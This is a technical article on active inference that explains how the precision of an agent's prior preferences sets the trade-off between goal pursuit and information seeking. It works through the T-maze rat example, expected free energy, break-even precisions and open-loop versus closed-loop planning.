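# Preference precision in active inference: balancing goal pursuit against information seeking

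## What an active inference agent prefers, and how sharply

Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience, now also used in artificial intelligence, that treats perception, learning and action as inference under one probabilistic model. An active inference agent's goals are expressed as a probability distribution over outcomes, called its prior preferences, rather than as a separate reward signal. The outcomes it wants are the ones with high probability. The agent evaluates a course of action by adding how well it would satisfy those preferences to how much the agent would learn from it. Sharpening the preferences enlarges differences in the first quantity but does not change the second. The sharpness, or preference precision, therefore determines how much information the agent will give up for a better outcome. The designer has to choose this value, usually with little guidance.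 In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) observe that researchers have given hardly any attention to how the preference distribution should look.

### A rat, a cue and two arms

The standard example is a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. In the version used in *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016), the rat starts at the centre. One of the two upper arms contains food, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The rat has two moves and cannot leave an upper arm once it enters. If it doesn't know where the food is, it does best to go down, read the cue, and then take the arm the cue indicates.

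What the rat needs to know about its situation is a hidden state: where it is (four places) and which side has the food (two contexts), so eight states in all. What it actually perceives is an observation, and there are seven of those: being at the centre, food or no food in the left arm, food or no food in the right arm, and the cue pointing left or right. The rat's generative model, its account of how states produce observations and how actions change states, consists of arrays that Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, set out entry by entry:

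- A, the likelihood array, holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The centre looks the same in both contexts, the cue is always right, and in the 2016 simulations the correct arm yields food 98% of the time.
- B, the transition array, holds the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. Moving changes the rat's place and never the context, and from an upper arm every action leads back to that same arm.
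- C, the preference array, holds one number for each observation.

A policy is a sequence of actions that the agent evaluates as a whole. The rat has ten policies, including "left, then stay" and "cue, then right".

The rule for choosing combines this model with two measures from information theory. Entropy, H[P] = −Σ P(x) ln P(x), measures how uncertain a distribution is, in nats when the logarithm is natural. A rat that thinks left and right equally likely has ln 2 = 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the context, all of which the cue removes, but a rat that is already 95% sure has only 0.199 nats to remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[Q‖P] = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)), measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and it becomes very large when Q puts weight on something that P makes nearly impossible.

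### Why wants take the form of probabilities

The hungry rat's model contains two distributions over the same seven observations. The forecast, Q(o|π), is what the rat would observe if it followed policy π. The preference, P(o), does not have to be realistic. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an optimism bias, because the model treats preferred sensations as more likely, which makes the actions that bring them about more plausible. The rat "believes" it will find food only in the sense that its model assigns a probability distribution to observations, which implies nothing about its psychology.

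In active inference, ln P(o) acts as a utility. Schwartenbeck and Friston gave food a value of +4, an empty arm −4, and everything else 0. The rat therefore "expects" food in a given arm exp(4), or about 55, times as strongly as it expects to be at the centre, and exp(8), or about 3,000, times as strongly as it expects to find that arm empty. After normalisation, the two food observations together have 97.3% of the probability.

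Adding a constant to every entry changes nothing, because the normalisation cancels it. Multiplying every entry by a constant does matter in active inference. In ordinary decision theory, by contrast, an expected-utility maximiser behaves the same if all its utilities double, because the scale of a utility function has no meaning. Friston and colleagues point out that utilities written as log probabilities are measured in nats, the same unit as information, so an agent can weigh utility against information.

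### Expected free energy

The score that does the weighing is expected free energy, G. For one future time step,

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π))].

The agent sums this over the steps of a policy and favours policies with low G. The expectation in the first term, E[ln P(o)], is the pragmatic value. It is the average log probability that the preferences assign to the observations the policy would produce. The second expectation is the epistemic value. It measures how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, averaged over the possible observations. Some authors call the pragmatic value "extrinsic" or "instrumental" and the epistemic value "intrinsic".

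The same quantity has a second form:

G(π) = D(Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)) + E[H[P(o|s)]].

Risk is the divergence between forecast and preferred observations. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the state. The two forms are equivalent because epistemic value equals the entropy of the forecast observations minus the ambiguity. Subtracting that entropy from −E[ln P(o)] gives the risk, and the ambiguity remains as a separate term.

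The scores below are for the first move alone, in rounded nats, and assume utilities of +4, 0 and −4, the 98% arms, and a rat that has no information about where the food is.

| First move | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | −4.721 | 0 | 4.721 | 0 | 4.721 |
| Enter the left arm | −4.721 | 0.595 | 4.027 | 0.098 | 4.125 |
| Read the cue | −4.721 | 0.693 | 4.027 | 0 | 4.027 |

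All three moves have the same pragmatic value, because an even gamble between +4 and −4 is worth as much on average as a certain 0. An agent that cared only about expected utility would have no reason to read the cue first. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, built a three-armed puzzle around exactly this tie. Epistemic value breaks it. The arm comes a close second, since finding food there also reveals where the food is, only with a little noise. (Of course the rat then learns the answer too late to use it, which a score for one move cannot register and planning ahead can.)

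Once the rat has read the cue, it has nothing left to learn about the context, so pragmatic value determines its choice. The indicated arm scores 0.88 and the other arm 8.56. Learning across trials has a similar effect. In the 2016 simulation, the food stayed on one side after the first couple of trials. The rat went to the cue first for about 20 of the 32 trials, became confident about the side, and from then on went straight to the food.

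Some versions of the theory place preferences on hidden states instead of observations. Torresan and colleagues do this, as does *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), which describes the preference distribution as proportional to an exponentiated reward. The choice makes no difference when the agent observes the state directly. Under noisy observation, the state version of risk is at least as large as the observation version that follows from it, because noise cannot increase the difference between two distributions. A precision tuned for one version may therefore not carry over to the other.

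### Learning where one is, and learning how the world works

So far the rat has known how the maze works and lacked only the context. An agent can also be unsure of the entries of A and B. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, use the example of a cup of tea, where whether it contains milk is a hidden state and how milky tea tastes is part of the model's parameters. Information about parameters adds a further term to epistemic value, the expected divergence between beliefs about A after and before an observation. *Planning and navigation as active inference* calls this novelty and information about hidden states salience. Torresan and colleagues include one novelty term for A and another for B.

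Novelty shrinks as the agent learns, so fixed preferences gain influence over time. In one simulation by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, a rat chose between a safe arm with a small reward and a risky arm with a large one, without knowing the odds in the risky arm. It mostly took the risky arm at first, but after about ten trials it had settled on the true figure of 50% and moved to the safe arm. Information about a state that keeps changing does not shrink in this way, so the balance the designer set at the start persists. In a second simulation, the odds changed at random from trial to trial. The rat knew they were either 75% or 25%, and a cue showed which applied. It read the cue on every trial.

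An arm with even odds also attracts the rat while the rat is still unsure of those odds. Once the rat is certain that the chance is 50%, the arm is only ambiguous, which counts against it.

### Where the score came from

Active inference replaced reward with prior beliefs before it took up information seeking. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) solved the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must escape a valley, without invoking reward, value or utility. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* extended the argument to optimal control, where prior beliefs can replace cost functions. In *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013), agents choose the policies that minimise the divergence between the states they can reach and the states they desire. This divergence is the risk term on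 its own, and minimising it favours keeping options open as well as reaching goals. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) then introduced the split between pragmatic and epistemic value. In its account, an agent pursues information until there is none left to gain, after which its preferences govern what it does. *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?* (Ortega and Braun, 2015) offered a complementary interpretation of the information terms as information-processing costs.

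Active inference may not require an agent to value information in this way, although the early papers suggest that it does. Perception in active inference minimises variational free energy, a measure of how badly the model accounts for what the agent has observed. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) show that G is not simply variational free energy extended to the future, and that the extension they regard as natural discourages exploration. Nuijten and colleagues derive G, plus a term for the cost of changing beliefs, from variational free energy, but only by adding "epistemic priors" that they choose in order to produce G. The exchange rate of one nat of preference for one nat of information therefore seems to be part of the definition of G, rather than a consequence of the account of perception alone. If so, the preference precision is a modelling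 choice that a designer can change without violating the rules of inference.

### Preference precision

To vary the sharpness of the preferences while keeping their order, write them as

P(o) = exp(λc(o))/Z.

Here c is the utility vector, which gives the unscaled desirability of each outcome, λ is the preference precision, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In the maze, let c be +1 for food, −1 for an empty arm and 0 otherwise. Then λ = 4 gives the preferences used by Schwartenbeck and Friston. Friston and colleagues (2016) gave their rat utilities of +3 and −3, which is the same c with λ = 3, so its preferences make food about 20 times as probable as a neutral outcome. At λ = 1 the two food observations together have 59% of the probability, and at λ = 0 all seven observations are equally probable and the rat has no goal. Torresan and colleagues distinguish soft goals from hard ones.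 In the terms used here, soft preferences spread the probability over several outcomes, and hard preferences, at very large λ, put nearly all of it on one.

The formula depends only on the product λc. A λ of 4 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of c, and two papers can describe the same agent with different values of λ and c.

Under this definition, the pragmatic value of a time step is λE[c(o)] − ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every policy, two policies differ in pragmatic value by λ times the difference in their expected c. Epistemic value does not contain λ, so there can be a break-even precision, a value of λ at which an informative option and a preferred but uninformative one score equally.

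For continuous quantities such as body temperature, modellers often use a Gaussian preference with a preferred value μ and a variance σ². Its precision is the inverse variance, 1/σ². Apart from a constant, the log preference for an outcome o is −(o − μ)²/(2σ²), so the penalty for a miss grows with the square of its size. If the preferred temperature is 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the precision is 4 and the penalty for a 1 °C miss is 2 nats. Halving the standard deviation raises the precision to 16 and the penalty to 8 nats. Even a forecast centred on the preferred value has an expected penalty if it is uncertain, equal to half the precision times the variance of the forecast. A Gaussian precision means little without its units, because the same preference has a different precision in Fahrenheit.

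### Other precisions with similar names

Three further parameters also go by the name of precision, and each changes behaviour in its own way.

| Precision | What it scales | When it is high | When it is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference precision (λ) | The utilities c inside P(o) | Goals outweigh information | Information outweighs goals; exploration aims at what the agent does not know |
| Policy precision (γ) | The whole of G, in P(π) ∝ exp(−γG(π)) | The agent nearly always takes the policy with the lowest G | Choices between policies are close to random |
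| Action precision (α) | The log probability of each action, after the agent has combined its policies | The agent nearly always takes the best-supported action | Actions vary even when the agent is clear about its policy |
| Sensory precision | The sharpness of the likelihood array A | Observations change beliefs a lot, and looking is worthwhile | The agent leans on its prior beliefs, and looking yields little |

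Policy precision, γ, is the easiest to confuse with λ. Suppose the rat chooses among its four first moves using the scores given earlier. At γ = 1, it reads the cue 30% of the time, enters each arm 27% of the time and otherwise stays put. At γ = 8, it reads the cue 52% of the time and almost never stays put. The moves rank in the same order at both values because γ multiplies both parts of G. Changing λ rescales only the pragmatic part, so it can change which policy ranks highest. But if all policies offer the same amount of information, γ and λ affect choices only through their product, so we cannot distinguish their effects from the choices alone.

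Low policy precision produces exploration, as *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes, but the exploration is random. Schwartenbeck and colleagues removed the novelty term from a simulated rat that could choose a risky arm with a 75% chance of reward. The rat never discovered that the risky arm was better when its policy precision was high, but did so slowly and by accident when it was low. Randomness can thus make up for missing curiosity, but the agent makes many poor choices that teach it nothing.

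The case for separating preference precision from policy precision (γ) goes back to Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2014), who modelled a trust game between two people in *A formal model of interpersonal inference*. They argue that a single noise parameter lumps together error, exploration and a real tendency to spread choices in proportion to their returns. They gave preferences a separate sensitivity parameter, which an experimenter could in principle measure outside the task, and used policy precision to represent the agent's confidence that it can reach its goals. Many later models also update γ with experience.

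Action precision, α, applies one step later. Several policies may begin with the same move, so the agent first adds up the support for each move and then chooses one. The higher α is, the more consistently it chooses the move with the most support. Schwartenbeck and colleagues set α to 4 in their learning simulations and to 16 in their simulations with a cue. Torresan and colleagues always take the best-supported action, which is equivalent to an infinite α.

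Sensory precision affects what the agent believes as well as what it does. If the arms in the maze indicated the context correctly 90% of the time instead of 98%, entering one would yield 0.368 nats of information about the context instead of 0.595. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes how sensory and policy precision work against each other, with their balance determining whether an agent's beliefs about who is speaking depend mainly on what it hears or on what it believes it is doing.

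Readers can't tell from the symbols alone which precision a paper means. Moutoussis and colleagues write β for the sensitivity of preferences, so a high β means sharp preferences. In the 2016 maze paper, β is the inverse of policy precision, so a high β means erratic choices. Authors have used "inverse temperature" for both preference precision and policy precision.

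## How precision sets the weight of goals against information

The preference precision λ fixes the rate at which an agent trades utility for information. The pragmatic value of one time step is λE[c(o)] − ln Z, so the step's expected free energy is

G = −λE[c(o)] + ln Z − I,

where I is the expected information gain, another name for epistemic value. Over a policy of T steps the terms add up to

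G(π) = −λU(π) + T ln Z − I(π),

where U(π) is the policy's total expected utility and I(π) its total expected information gain.

### The price of a nat

Two policies of equal length have the same T ln Z, which cancels when the agent compares them. Policy A scores better than policy B when

λ(U_A − U_B) + (I_A − I_B) > 0.

One extra nat of information therefore makes up for a loss of 1/λ units of utility. For the rat in the maze, one unit is the difference between food and a neutral outcome. At λ = 4 the rat would give up a quarter of a unit for one nat, and at λ = 0.25 it would give up four units.

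If the preferences make one outcome twice as probable as another, their log probabilities differ by 0.693 nats, which is also how much information an agent gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, learning which of k equally likely possibilities is true makes up for an outcome that the preferences make k times less probable.

ln Z does not cancel between policies of different lengths. In the maze at λ = 4 it equals 4.721, so an extra step adds 0.721 nats to G even if the rat finds food on that step. Scoring every policy over the same horizon avoids this. Mixing units can also distort the rate, since code that measures information in bits and log preferences in nats gives information 1.44 times its intended weight.

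The log odds of choosing A over B are γ[λ(U_A − U_B) + (I_A − I_B)], so utility has weight γλ in the choice and information has weight γ. Policy precision γ can't change the sign of the bracket, so it doesn't change the ranking as long as nothing else influences the choice. The choice rule that Nuijten and colleagues derive also contains a prior over plans, and if γ multiplies G but not the prior, it can change which plan is most probable. A prior over actions can also penalize information seeking directly. In one of their test environments, the prior makes reading the cue less probable by a factor of 1.2, which is a penalty of 0.18 nats for any λ.

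### Break-even precision

Suppose an agent has one move and two options. The safe option has utility 1 and provides no information. The informative option has utility 0 and reveals which of two equally likely contexts holds, a gain of 0.693 nats. There are three possible outcomes, the safe one and two cue readings, so Z = exp(λ) + 2. At λ = 2, ln Z is 2.240. The safe option scores −2 + 2.240 = 0.240 and the informative option scores 2.240 − 0.693 = 1.546. Lower is better, so the agent prefers the safe option by 1.307 nats.

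The two options score equally at the break-even precision,

λ* = (I_informative − I_safe) / (U_safe − U_informative),

which here is 0.693/1 = 0.693. Below that value the agent ranks the informative option first, and above it the safe one. If one option offers both more utility and more information, it wins at every positive λ and there is no break-even point.

A less reliable cue lowers λ*. If the cue is right 80% of the time, the agent still has 0.500 nats of uncertainty after reading it, so the gain is 0.193 nats and λ* falls to 0.193. The table gives the probability that the agent chooses the informative option.

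| λ | Perfect cue, γ = 1 | Perfect cue, γ = 8 | 80% cue, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.996 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.21 | below 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.04 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |

At λ = 0.25, the agent favours the perfect cue but slightly disfavours the unreliable one. Values change faster with λ in the γ = 8 column than in the γ = 1 column, but both columns cross one half at the same λ. At γ = 1, even an agent with no goals takes the informative option only two-thirds of the time, so frequent safe choices don't by themselves show that an agent's preferences are sharp.

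Break-even precision (λ*) varies with the choice and the moment. For a perfect cue, it falls to 0.199 once the agent is 95% sure of the context. The agent can therefore switch from exploring to exploiting while λ stays the same. With λ fixed at 0.25, it would favour the cue until it was about 93% sure of the context, and the safe option after that.

Some tasks, such as the rat's first move, have no break-even point because the options don't differ in utility. The cue ranks first at every λ, so an observer couldn't infer the precision of a rat that plans only one step ahead from its first move. The two-option example also leaves out how the agent could use what it learns. If its later actions can depend on that information, as in closed-loop planning, the informative option gains pragmatic value as well and λ* rises.

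### Information has a ceiling and precision does not

The expected information gain about a hidden state is the agent's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have left. The remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so the gain can't exceed the present uncertainty, which is at most ln N for N possible states. This limit grows slowly with N and is only 13.8 nats for a million states. The number of possible observations sets a similar limit on information about parameters. In a maze with seven possible observations, one observation can't yield more than ln 7 = 1.95 nats about anything.

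The agent can't gain more information than it lacks, but the product λ(U_A − U_B) has no upper limit as λ grows. At λ = 20, resolving all the uncertainty about a million states doesn't make up for the loss of one unit of utility. As λ grows further, information gain ends up affecting only the choice between options of equal utility. A designer who sets λ too high therefore can't rely on the agent's ignorance to make it seek information again.

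The ceiling applies to a whole sequence of observations only if the planner updates its beliefs along the imagined sequence, and some planners do not. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, describes an agent that learns its model while it plans. The planner holds its beliefs about the parameters fixed over the horizon to keep the calculation tractable, so it can count the same information gain at several future steps. Replanning after every real action limits the error.

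Summing over steps can also shift the balance, because an informational term may count at every step while a preference about the final state counts once. For example, in one of Waldeck's grid worlds, the agent starts without knowing what it would observe in any cell, so each unvisited cell has an ambiguity of ln 25, or 3.2 nats, per step, against a preference of 4 for the goal. When Waldeck removed the reward for learning and left the penalty for ambiguity, the agent bumped into the wall beside the start in all 500 episodes. With the reward for learning in place, it reached the goal in about 96% of episodes. A λ that seems high compared with the information from one step may therefore be low compared with the sum over a long plan.

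### Gaussian preferences

When an agent has a Gaussian preference over a continuous quantity, the exchange rate changes with its distance from the target. An outcome at distance d from the preferred value costs λd²/2 nats, where λ is now the inverse variance. One nat therefore offsets a distance of

d = √(2/λ),

or about 1.41 standard deviations of the preference. In the body-temperature example, where λ is 4, one nat offsets a miss of 0.71 °C. Raising λ to 16 reduces that to 0.35 °C. Precision has to quadruple to halve the distance, whereas in the discrete case doubling λ halves the utility that a nat can buy.

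These distances compare a miss with a perfect hit. An agent that hasn't reached the target may instead have to choose between moving a little closer and learning something where it is. Suppose that at λ = 4 it can either move 0.5 °C towards the target or stay put and learn the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. The move saves 5.5 nats from 3 °C away, 1.5 nats from 1 °C away, and only 0.5 nats from 0.5 °C away, which is less than the 0.693 nats gained by learning the answer. The agent will move towards the target until it is within about 0.6 °C and then prefer to learn.

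This may suit a thermostat, which can experiment with little risk when conditions are comfortable, but it suits a lost robot less well. The robot needs a map most when it is far from its target, yet that is when it gives the map the least weight relative to the next step in what looks like the right direction. Planning further ahead can correct this to the extent that the planner predicts how the map would help the robot get closer to its target later.

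Information gain about a continuous quantity has no fixed upper limit, since a measurement can always be more exact, but it also grows slowly. For Gaussian beliefs, halving the standard deviation yields 0.693 nats, and reducing it tenfold yields 2.30. By contrast, being ten times as far from the target makes the penalty a hundred times as large.

### Does the balance need tuning?

Supporters of active inference often present the shared unit as an answer to the problem of balancing exploration and exploitation. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, for instance, contrast classical methods, which treat the two drives separately and rely on heuristics, with expected free energy, which unifies them. If that means that nobody has to set the balance, the algebra contradicts it. Dividing G by λ doesn't affect the ranking of policies of equal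 length, and minimising the result is the same as maximising

U(π) + (1/λ) I(π).

This is an ordinary reward plus an information bonus with weight 1/λ. Reinforcement learning has long used bonuses of this general kind. Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention the upper confidence bound algorithm, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to options that the agent has not tried for a long time. A designer who sets λ = 2 has chosen a bonus weight of 0.5, whether or not the design document mentions a bonus. (Regret results for weighted curiosity bear on how large that weight should be, and so on the choice of λ.)

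Published agents confirm that someone does the setting. Nuijten and colleagues gave their maze agent a preference precision of 2, which puts 65% of the probability on the rewarded arm and about 9% on each of the other four locations. Their derivation of planning from variational inference works for any preference distribution and doesn't single out that value. A later paper, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, makes the separation explicit. It treats the scaling of rewards inside the preference distribution as one choice and the form of the planning objective as another, independent of the first. (Its symbol λ, in this context, is a temperature that divides the reward, so it corresponds to 1/λ here.)

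Unlike a hand-made bonus, active inference specifies how to measure information, and its bonus shrinks by itself as the agent learns, so the designer doesn't need a separate schedule for reducing exploration. But the designer still has to choose the starting weight, unless the preferences come from another source already in the form of probabilities.

Comparing agents with and without the information terms can't establish whether that weight is right. In the maze of Nuijten and colleagues, the full agent read the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes, while two versions without the information terms never read the cue and succeeded about half the time. But the full agent gave up nothing by reading the cue, because only the agent's final location mattered and four steps were enough to visit the cue and still reach an arm. The maze result shows that some weight on information is better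 than none. In a larger grid world, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, a planner without the information terms succeeded in 89% of episodes, the same rate as the full agent, and took about 27 steps on average, compared with 31 for the full agent.

### Why information has a weight of one

In G, information gain has a coefficient of exactly one. Whether anything justifies that coefficient is a separate dispute from the choice of λ. The usual argument runs as follows. An agent minimises variational free energy, so it must expect to go on doing so and should choose policies with low free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues object that the argument presupposes a single definition of the free energy of the future. They set two conditions for a natural extension. It should be a divergence between the agent's approximate beliefs and its model, as variational free energy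 is, and it should be an upper bound on the surprise the agent can expect. The quantity that meets both, which they call the free energy of the future, differs from G in one term:

FEF = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P̃(o,s)]

G = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P̃(o,s)]

Here P̃ is the agent's model with its preferences built in. FEF contains the belief about the state after the observation, and G contains the belief before it. FEF exceeds G by the expected information gain I, so G = FEF − I. Millidge and colleagues conclude that G contains epistemic value "by construction". They add that G is normally a lower bound on expected surprise, so an agent can reduce G without reducing the surprise it is supposed to avoid.

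The weight of information in FEF depends on where the preferences enter the model. Millidge and colleagues put them in the likelihood, so FEF penalizes information gain. If the preferences are instead a distribution over observations, as in the usual G, the posterior terms cancel and FEF reduces to −E[ln P̃(o)]. Information then has no weight, and in the two-option example the agent takes the safe option at any λ above zero. The coefficient on information can be minus one, zero or plus one, depending on choices that all look reasonable as extensions of free energy.

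Their proposed replacement, the free energy of the expected future, is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, taken over states and observations together. It contains the same information gain as G and has a clearer rationale, but it removes the penalty for ambiguity, leaving only the risk term. For the rat's first move, entering an arm and reading the cue both have a risk of 4.027, so the rat would be indifferent between them. In the two-option example, a cue that is right 80% of the time, or even one no better than a coin toss, would be valued at the same 0.693 nats as a perfect one. Millidge and colleagues describe the effect as an additional exploratory drive, but for an agent surrounded by noisy sources it looks more like a defect. They argue only that the free energy principle hasn't been shown to require G, not that anyone should stop using it.

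### Which version of G has a justification

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues ask whether one of the four formulas for G in the literature can serve as the root from which the others follow. If the root is risk over observations plus ambiguity, they recover the formula with pragmatic value and information gain exactly, and the other two as upper bounds, but they find no derivation of this root from first principles. If the root is risk over states plus ambiguity, there is a justification that starts from the assumption that the agent aims to bring about its preferred states. The formula with information gain is then only a lower bound on the root, so minimising it doesn't guarantee that the root gets smaller.

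The two roots can give different answers about whether a cue is worth reading. Suppose that in the two-option example the utilities are on states, the context is part of the state, and the agent doesn't prefer one context to the other. Before any observation, both options leave the context equally uncertain, and neither has any ambiguity. The scores then differ only by λ, so the agent doesn't favour the cue at any positive λ. The formula with information gain gives λ* = 0.693 for the same situation. Nuijten and colleagues and Waldeck use preferences over states but treat the context as a parameter with its own information term, which restores the 0.693. Whether the agent seeks information about a variable may therefore depend on whether the modeller treats it as a state or a parameter.

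Champion and colleagues also show that preferences over observations can be impossible to match with any preferences over states. Their example has two states and two observations, and each state produces its usual observation 60% of the time. An agent that wants the first observation with probability 0.8 would need to want the first state with probability 2 and the second with probability −1. With this much noise, no distribution over states can produce the first observation more than 60% of the time. If the observations have utilities of 1 and 0, the agent's preference corresponds to a precision of λ = 1.386, but the highest compatible value is ln 1.5 = 0.405. λ has no upper limit in general, but sensory noise imposes one when preferences over states and over observations have to agree. Champion and colleagues stress that this is a problem for the derivations. An agent with preferences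 over only observations or only states can still plan coherently.

### The replies

Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, offers a reply from physics. It starts from a general equation of motion with random fluctuations and considers organisms large enough for the fluctuations in their own dynamics to be negligible. The most likely path of such an organism's internal and active states minimises expected free energy. On this view, preferences describe the states the organism tends to occupy, so their precision is a property of the organism that nobody has to choose. Champion and colleagues point out that the argument that the different formulas for G agree requires sensing to be almost free of noise. For discrete states, each state must produce a unique observation. This requirement excludes the 80% cue and most situations in which an agent would have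 to weigh a doubtful source of information against a preferred outcome. The physics account also gives little help to the designer of an artificial agent, because the agent has no habitual states before it is built.

In another defence, a statistical one, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents expected free energy as information gain with added costs or constraints, and grounds it in Bayesian decision theory and the theory of optimal experimental design. Each theory supports one part of G. In decision theory, an agent maximises expected utility and values information by how much it improves later decisions, while in optimal experimental design, a scientist chooses the experiment with the greatest expected information gain. Neither theory determines how many units of utility a nat of information is worth, so adding the two parts still requires an exchange rate from elsewhere.

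The most developed reply derives G-based planning from variational inference by adding epistemic priors. De Vries and colleagues published a first version in April 2025, and Nuijten and colleagues later refined it. The derivation answers the complaint that G can't be part of a variational objective, but it doesn't explain the coefficient on information, because the priors are chosen to produce G. One of them is proportional to exp(D), where D is the divergence between beliefs about the parameters after and before an observation. Replacing it with exp(κD) works equally well and gives that information a weight of κ.

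In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues rewrite the epistemic priors as entropy terms added to a common objective. With no added terms, the agent performs ordinary inference on a model that includes its preferences. Adding a term for the uncertainty of its actions turns this into planning for expected reward, with no weight on information. Adding further terms for transitions and observations produces planning with expected free energy, G. They write that only the choice of these terms is specific to active inference.

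In the 2025 formulation by Nuijten and Lukashchuk, the observation term is the ambiguity alone. The 2026 formulation also subtracts the expected information about the parameters. In the two-option example, with the context as a parameter, the break-even precision is zero under the 2025 formulation and 0.693 under the 2026 one. Both formulations are variational and count as active inference.

The missing derivation matters less than the dispute suggests for a designer who is free to set λ, because an agent with precision λ and a weight of κ on information ranks its policies exactly as an agent with precision λ/κ and a weight of one. The coefficient κ becomes a constraint when the preferences are already fixed, for example by data, or when the agent can learn about several things at once. Changing λ changes the weight of all information relative to goals by the same factor, so it can't make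 an agent more curious about how the world changes than about what its sensors mean.

In G, each kind of information has a weight of one, although Waldeck's equations show a factor of two for information about the observation model and a factor of one for information about transitions. The extra unit appears because the equations replace ambiguity with the total uncertainty about the observation. That total includes the uncertainty from not knowing the parameters, which must be subtracted again.

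That equal weighting worked in both of Waldeck's grid worlds. In the one where the agent had to learn how its actions move it, the full planner took the safe detour in all 300 episodes, while a planner that used only preferences took the risky route every time and reached the goal in about half of them. According to Waldeck, the result requires that the agent can survive its exploration, that the unknown region is small enough for the novelty to run out, and that knowing the model changes the best route.

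## How planning ahead changes the value of information

The break-even precisions worked out so far assume that the agent values information for its own sake. Information can also be valuable because it leads to better choices later. A traffic report, for example, helps a driver get a faster road only if it can change the route. This instrumental value is measured in utility, so λ multiplies it along with every other utility in G. As λ grows, goals outweigh information valued for its own sake, but instrumental value stays in the same proportion to the other utilities.

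In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) follows Howard (1966) in defining the value of an observation as the expected utility of the best decision with it minus that of the best decision without it. This value is never negative, because an agent that decides well can always ignore the observation. A planner accounts for this value only if it represents the later decision as depending on the observation.

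### One cue, two planners

Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and each has a matching arm. The matching arm gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. The other arm has these probabilities reversed. Before choosing an arm, the agent can read a cue that reveals the context with certainty but lowers its total reward by 0.2. Choosing an arm ends the episode, except that a choice made without the cue is followed by one neutral, uninformative step. This makes both plans the same length, so ln Z cancels.

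A guess has an expected utility of 0, and its outcome provides 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information about the context. Reading the cue provides the full 0.693 nats, 0.325 more than guessing.

An open-loop planner scores fixed sequences such as "cue, then left" and "cue, then right". Each sequence sets the arm before the planner reads the cue, so the arm is still an even gamble and both sequences are worth −0.2. The planner therefore prefers the cue only while 0.2λ is less than 0.325, or λ is below about 1.6.

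A closed-loop planner can evaluate the plan of checking the cue and then choosing whichever arm it indicates. That plan has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0 for guessing. The table shows how strongly each planner favours the cue, in nats.

| λ | Open-loop planner | Closed-loop planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.925 |
| 1.63 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 4 | −0.475 | 2.725 |
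| 10 | −1.675 | 6.325 |

Raising λ weakens the open-loop planner's incentive to read the cue and strengthens the closed-loop planner's. Although a higher λ means sharper preferences, raising it from 1 to 4 lowers the open-loop agent's average reward from 0.6 to 0. At λ = 1, the agent reads the cue, replans with what it learned and takes the correct arm, whereas at λ = 4 it guesses without reading the cue.

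The break-even precision of 1.6 applies to a planner that counts information once over the whole sequence. A planner that doesn't update its beliefs along the imagined sequence counts some information twice, because it still credits the arm with 0.368 nats after the cue. The double counting happens to help here, since it raises the break-even precision to 0.693/0.2, or about 3.5.

### Replanning does not close the loop

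Most agents replan after every real observation, which can make an open-loop planner look closed-loop. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) distinguish the two kinds of planner in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*. Replanning improves the choices an agent makes after an observation, but the agent has to decide whether to seek that observation beforehand, when an open-loop planner is still comparing fixed action sequences.

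Their test, the Reactivity Maze, is designed to make fixed continuations do badly. The agent moves around a ring of five locations, and a hidden context determines which of two candidate locations is the goal. Ending at the goal scores +1, and ending elsewhere on the ring scores −1. The agent can also turn down a knob that makes its moves unreliable and drops it into a safe state worth 0.33. A cue reveals the context, but afterwards the agent resumes from a random location on the ring. Any fixed move from there reaches the goal one time in five, for an average of −0.6. An agent that knows the context and can see where it has landed can reach the goal every time.

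Nuijten and colleagues ran an earlier version over 200 episodes. An agent using standard open-loop planning with G read the cue in 66% of them and reached the goal in 61%. An agent using sophisticated inference, a closed-loop scheme, read the cue every time and reached the goal in 94%. In their T-maze, where moves are reliable, both planners were perfect.

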